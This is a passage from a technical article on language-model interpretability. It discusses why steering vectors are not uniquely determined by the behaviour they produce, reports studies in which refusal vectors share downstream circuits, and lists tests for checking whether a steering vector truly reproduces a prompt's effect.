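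The two positions are compatible. Bigelow and colleagues' formula predicts how often a behaviour appears, and it could be right even if prompts and vectors never produced the same activation.

### Why behaviour doesn't single out one vector

Even a vector that reproduces the prompt's behaviour perfectly may be only one of many that would. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give the basic argument. For small changes, the effect of a steering vector $\mathbf{z}$ on the next-token scores is approximately $J\mathbf{z}$, where the matrix $J$ describes how sensitive the scores are to each entry of the activation. If some vector $\mathbf{n}$ satisfies $J\mathbf{n} = 0$, then

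$$J(\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{n}) = J\mathbf{z},$$

so $\mathbf{z}$ and $\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{n}$ have the same effect. If the scores depend only on the first of two entries, for example, the vectors (2, 0) and (2, 5) are interchangeable, although the angle between them is about 68 degrees.

The argument needs a single such $\mathbf{n}$ that works for every input, even though $J$ changes from one input to the next. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated how many dimensions are available for $\mathbf{n}$ from how activations vary across 200 prompts. That method can't reveal more than 200 dimensions, however many the model uses. It also identifies directions in which activations rarely vary, and later layers may still respond to changes in those directions. They acknowledge that they haven't verified that later layers ignore them.

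They also tested the idea on five traits in two models by adding random vectors perpendicular to the steering vector. Scores from text classifiers differed by about an eighth of a standard deviation on average, below their threshold for a negligible effect. The added vectors had a length of one, though, so the test is only demanding if the steering vector isn't much longer.

Adding the perpendicular vector did, however, change the raw next-token scores. When it was as long as the steering vector, it moved the steered Qwen model's scores by 85 to 105 percent as much as steering had. In Llama, the figure was 54 to 84 percent. A politeness classifier may not distinguish the steering vector from its sum with the perpendicular one, but the two clearly produce different outputs. A finer measure of behaviour would rule out some vectors that pass a coarser one.

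Vectors that look different at the steered layer can act through the same later components. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) made refusal vectors in three ways, and the cosine similarities between them were only 0.10 to 0.42. For each vector, they found the small set of connections between attention layers and MLPs that carries most of its effect. These sets overlapped by roughly 90 percent, and each worked well for the other vectors too.

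Cheng and colleagues also froze every attention weight at its unsteered value, which reduced the effect of steering by only 8.83 percent across three models. The vectors mostly changed what the heads copied, not where they attended. In a more extreme case, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found that a vector trained to improve mathematical reasoning and added near the top of a model worked just as well when added after the attention step. A prompt can't bypass attention this way, though it might still rely on the same connections as a vector once attention has brought in its information. Cheng and colleagues didn't test this, because they compared vectors only with each other.

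### Running the tests in order

The cheapest tests should come first, since a substitute that fails them may not need the others.

1. Compare outputs on new questions with the prompt, with the substitute and with neither, at the same level of coherence. Use next-token probabilities as well as a score for the behaviour. A substitute fails if it does worse than the prompt, but also if it does noticeably better or damages other abilities, because an exact copy would do neither.

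2. Copy the prompt's own activations into a run without it, one layer and position at a time and then several together. If only the combined copy works, the effect is spread out, and a vector at one site that succeeds must be doing something other than restoring the prompt's activation there.

3. Shrink the substitute to the length of the natural shift, then compare the full-sized version with other directions of the same length. If the effect vanishes at the natural size, the substitute depends on an unusually strong push. If a vector for another task works equally well, its direction isn't specific to the behaviour.

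4. Measure the relative error at the steered layer and every layer above it, using a reworded prompt as the benchmark. An error that starts high and then falls suggests that the model reaches a similar state by a different route. If the error stays high while the outputs agree, the activations differ in ways that the output test doesn't detect.

5. Change what the model has to do next, for instance by swapping the operation, the question or the answer labels. A substitute that later layers use as they use the prompt should lead to a different, predictable answer each time. If the same word keeps appearing, the edit is probably pushing the output directly.

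6. Find out which later components the effect depends on, by limiting neurons to their normal range or by blocking connections, and do the same for the prompt. If limiting the neurons removes the substitute's effect but leaves the prompt's intact, the substitute relies on activity that the prompt doesn't need. If it removes neither, the substitute may still rely on an unusual combination of normal values, which this test can't detect.
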